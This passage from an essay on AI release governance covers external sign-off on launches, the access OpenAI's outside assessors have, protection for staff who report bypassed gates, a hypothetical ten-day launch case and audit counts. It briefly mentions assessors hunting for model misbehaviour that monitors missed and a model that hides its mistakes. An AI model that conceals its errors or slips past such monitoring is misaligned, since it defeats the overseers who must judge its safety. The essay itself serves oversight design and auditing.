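The signature check also applies only to releases that go through the software. A team can bypass it by giving customers a model directly, perhaps calling it a trial. The company therefore needs to control access to the model's weights as well as to the release software.

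### An approval held outside the company

An outside body that holds one of the signatures required for a release can stop it even when everyone inside the company wants it. The body could be a regulator, an evaluator or a foundation, as long as the company can't replace it during a review. If the company can end the contract at will, the directors can dismiss the body and then launch. To prevent this, the contract could require a year's notice of termination and keep the outside signature mandatory for every model already in testing.

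The outside body also needs enough time. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists how long outside testers had before several launches. SecureBio had eight days with two early versions of GPT-5.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch. If the release doesn't require a tester's signature, a tester who runs out of time can only report less. Requiring the signature gives the company a reason to provide access early.

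An outside evaluator that depends on the company for most of its income may approve too readily, while one that fears blame for an accident may never approve anything. A company can require written reasons for a refusal and allow an appeal to a second outside body, but an evaluator's failure to respond should never count as approval.

### What OpenAI's assessors can see

No published terms give such a signature to the four organisations that OpenAI admitted in November 2026, but they can examine a good deal. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, drawing on TechCrunch, reports that Apollo will see relevant code and data, reinforcement learning records that include the models' reasoning, and unfinished models, which it can question directly. According to thezvi, METR will be able to search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the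 company's own tests and monitors missed.

These are useful ways of finding a dangerous model, and OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data from Apollo just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo's access is limited to agreed questions, models and periods. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo may also explain the limits of its work publicly. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the restrictions could leave Apollo without a definitive finding.

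Transluce, which is examining OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks, may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Altman had pledged in September to match Anthropic's promise of evaluators with the same access as employees. thezvi argues that these terms fall well short of that because the projects are brief, the assessors can't read the company's Slack messages, and none of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The last gap matters most for protecting blockers, since an assessor could discover that a model hides its mistakes without learning that an executive had reclassified the same finding a week earlier. A second project for Transluce, planned for early 2027, comes closer to filling that gap because it would include information on how test results affect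 release decisions.

### Staff who report a bypass

Employees are often the only people who know that someone deleted a finding or released a model without passing the release gate. Protecting them from dismissal makes it riskier to do either in secret, and a company can strengthen that protection by letting them report directly to the board or the outside body.

Whistleblower protections work much better when a rule is clear enough that employees can tell when someone has broken it. An OpenAI employee who saw the chief executive reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice might have no violation to report, because the Preparedness Framework allows the chief executive to do so.

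Confidentiality rules can also stop staff from speaking up. thezvi writes that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on its Hugging Face report, apparently over how they shared information with outside collaborators. The dismissals may have been justified, but he argues that they could discourage others from talking to assessors. A company can reduce this fear by listing in advance what staff may always disclose to the outside body, such as test results, changes to tests and who requested those changes.

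### Ten days before a launch

A hypothetical developer has announced that it will release a new model on the 30th of the month. Its hard blocker is the 2,000-attempt pathogen test described earlier, which allows 4 failures on the first official run, 3 on the second and 2 on the third. The company also requires a 90-day wait for amendments and two signatures for every release, one of them from an outside body.

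On the 20th the model fails 9 times. The software locks the release and sends the result to the safety lead, the product manager and the outside body at the same time, so that nobody can summarise it first. The communications team drafts a notice of delay that afternoon, because a draft takes almost no work and delaying looks harder every day without one.

On the 21st the product manager disputes two of the nine failures, saying the replies contained nothing useful. He can't remove them himself. The testers mix the two replies with 40 others, including some that had counted as refusals, and give them to two graders who don't know the earlier scores. The graders overturn one failure, which leaves eight, so the model still fails.

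By the 22nd the engineers have found that six of the failures came from users who spread a request over several messages, and they start building a filter that reads whole conversations. An executive proposes raising the limit to 1 per cent. When she hears that the change wouldn't take effect for 90 days, she suggests calling the model a "preview", because she thinks the rule doesn't cover previews. The rule would still apply, because it covers any access by people outside the company whom the company hasn't vetted.

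On the 23rd, attackers find a flaw in the model already on sale and can use it to read other customers' files. Staff switch off file uploads at once, because they don't need permission to stop a system. Speed matters here. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI has a control for its research systems that can stop further output within 35 seconds of an order, and research teams don't have to build their own off switches.

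The company can then restore last month's version without a new review if that version passed every test, the test results are still current and it doesn't have the flaw. The release software only has to confirm that the files match the ones the signers approved. In this case, last month's version has the same flaw, so the engineers need a patch.

The written rule lets a patch through if it leaves the weights unchanged, gives the model no new users, tools or permissions, and passes a short test of the part it repairs. The two signers approve the patch that evening. The patch expires after seven days unless it also passes the full set of tests. This is not a waiver, because the hard blocker never covered such repairs. If the launch team tried to include the new model in the patch, the software would reject it because the weights had changed.

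The filter is ready on the 24th. Engineers try it repeatedly on the old test cases, which is fine because those runs are practice and can't count as a pass. They also check that it doesn't block ordinary biology homework.

The second official run starts on the 25th with 2,000 new cases. The results on the 26th show 5 failures, and the rule allows 3. The company may run the third test immediately, but if the model's true failure rate is 5 in 2,000, it has about a 12 per cent chance of 2 or fewer failures. A repair that lowered the rate to 1 in 2,000 would raise that chance to about 92 per cent, so the engineers decide to keep working.

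On the 27th the executives consider a narrower release. The rule has always allowed access for up to 50 vetted laboratories, meaning those that have passed identity checks, under close monitoring and only if the model passes a separate test. This model has passed it. OpenAI similarly limited Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers at first. A narrower release is legitimate because the company set its terms beforehand. If the executives had invented the category that morning, or defined "vetted" to include every paying customer, they would have been waiving the blocker.

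On the 28th the company announces that 50 laboratories will get the model on schedule and everyone else will wait. The next day, the head of sales asks a tester to drop the multi-message attacks from the third run, calling them unrealistic. The tester refuses and logs the request. On the 30th the laboratories get access after the outside body checks the list of names and signs.

The engineers finish a better filter the following week. The model fails once in the third run and goes on general sale 16 days late. If it had failed three times, the company would have had to delay again, however close the result was.

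### What an auditor should count

An auditor can start by counting the waivers for each release, grouped by the tier that granted them and by whether they expired on time. The count must be zero for hard blockers. If the company has renewed a waiver four times, it has effectively changed the rule.

The auditor should separately count findings reclassified in the final week before launch. Some of these changes are legitimate, because many tests finish late and people examine failures more closely than passes. To check, the auditor can mix the findings that the company downgraded with findings it left alone, and ask a reviewer who doesn't know which are which to classify them again. If the reviewer returns most of the downgraded findings to their original level, the launch date probably influenced the company's decisions.

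Repeated tests are harder to count, since a team that hides a bad run will leave it out of the test report. Computing logs show every run, including those stopped halfway. The auditor should compare the logs with the report and ask for an explanation of each run missing from the report.

The auditor also needs a copy of the rules from the day the review opened, to compare with the version in force at release. The comparison should cover test cases, grading instructions and definitions as well as limits. In the ten-day case, dropping the multi-message attacks would have made the test much easier without changing the limit.

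The counts mean more together than separately. The table shows invented figures for two companies that each made six releases.

| Over six releases | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Waivers of ordinary blockers | 5 | 0 |
| Findings downgraded in the final week | 2 | 14 |
| Test runs missing from the reports | 0 | 9 |
| Rules loosened during an open review | 0 | 3 |

Company B can truthfully advertise that it has never waived a safety finding. Company A looks worse on that measure, but its directors acknowledged the five risks they accepted, so someone can check whether those decisions were right.

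Zero waivers may also mean that the tests never find anything. Suppose each release faces 20 independent tests, and each test wrongly fails a good product 5 per cent of the time. Over six releases, a company that makes only good products should expect about six false blocks. Its chance of having none is 0.95¹²⁰, or about 0.2 per cent. Zero waivers is a good result if the records show failed tests that engineers then cleared, but if there are no failed tests, the auditor should ask to see the raw results.
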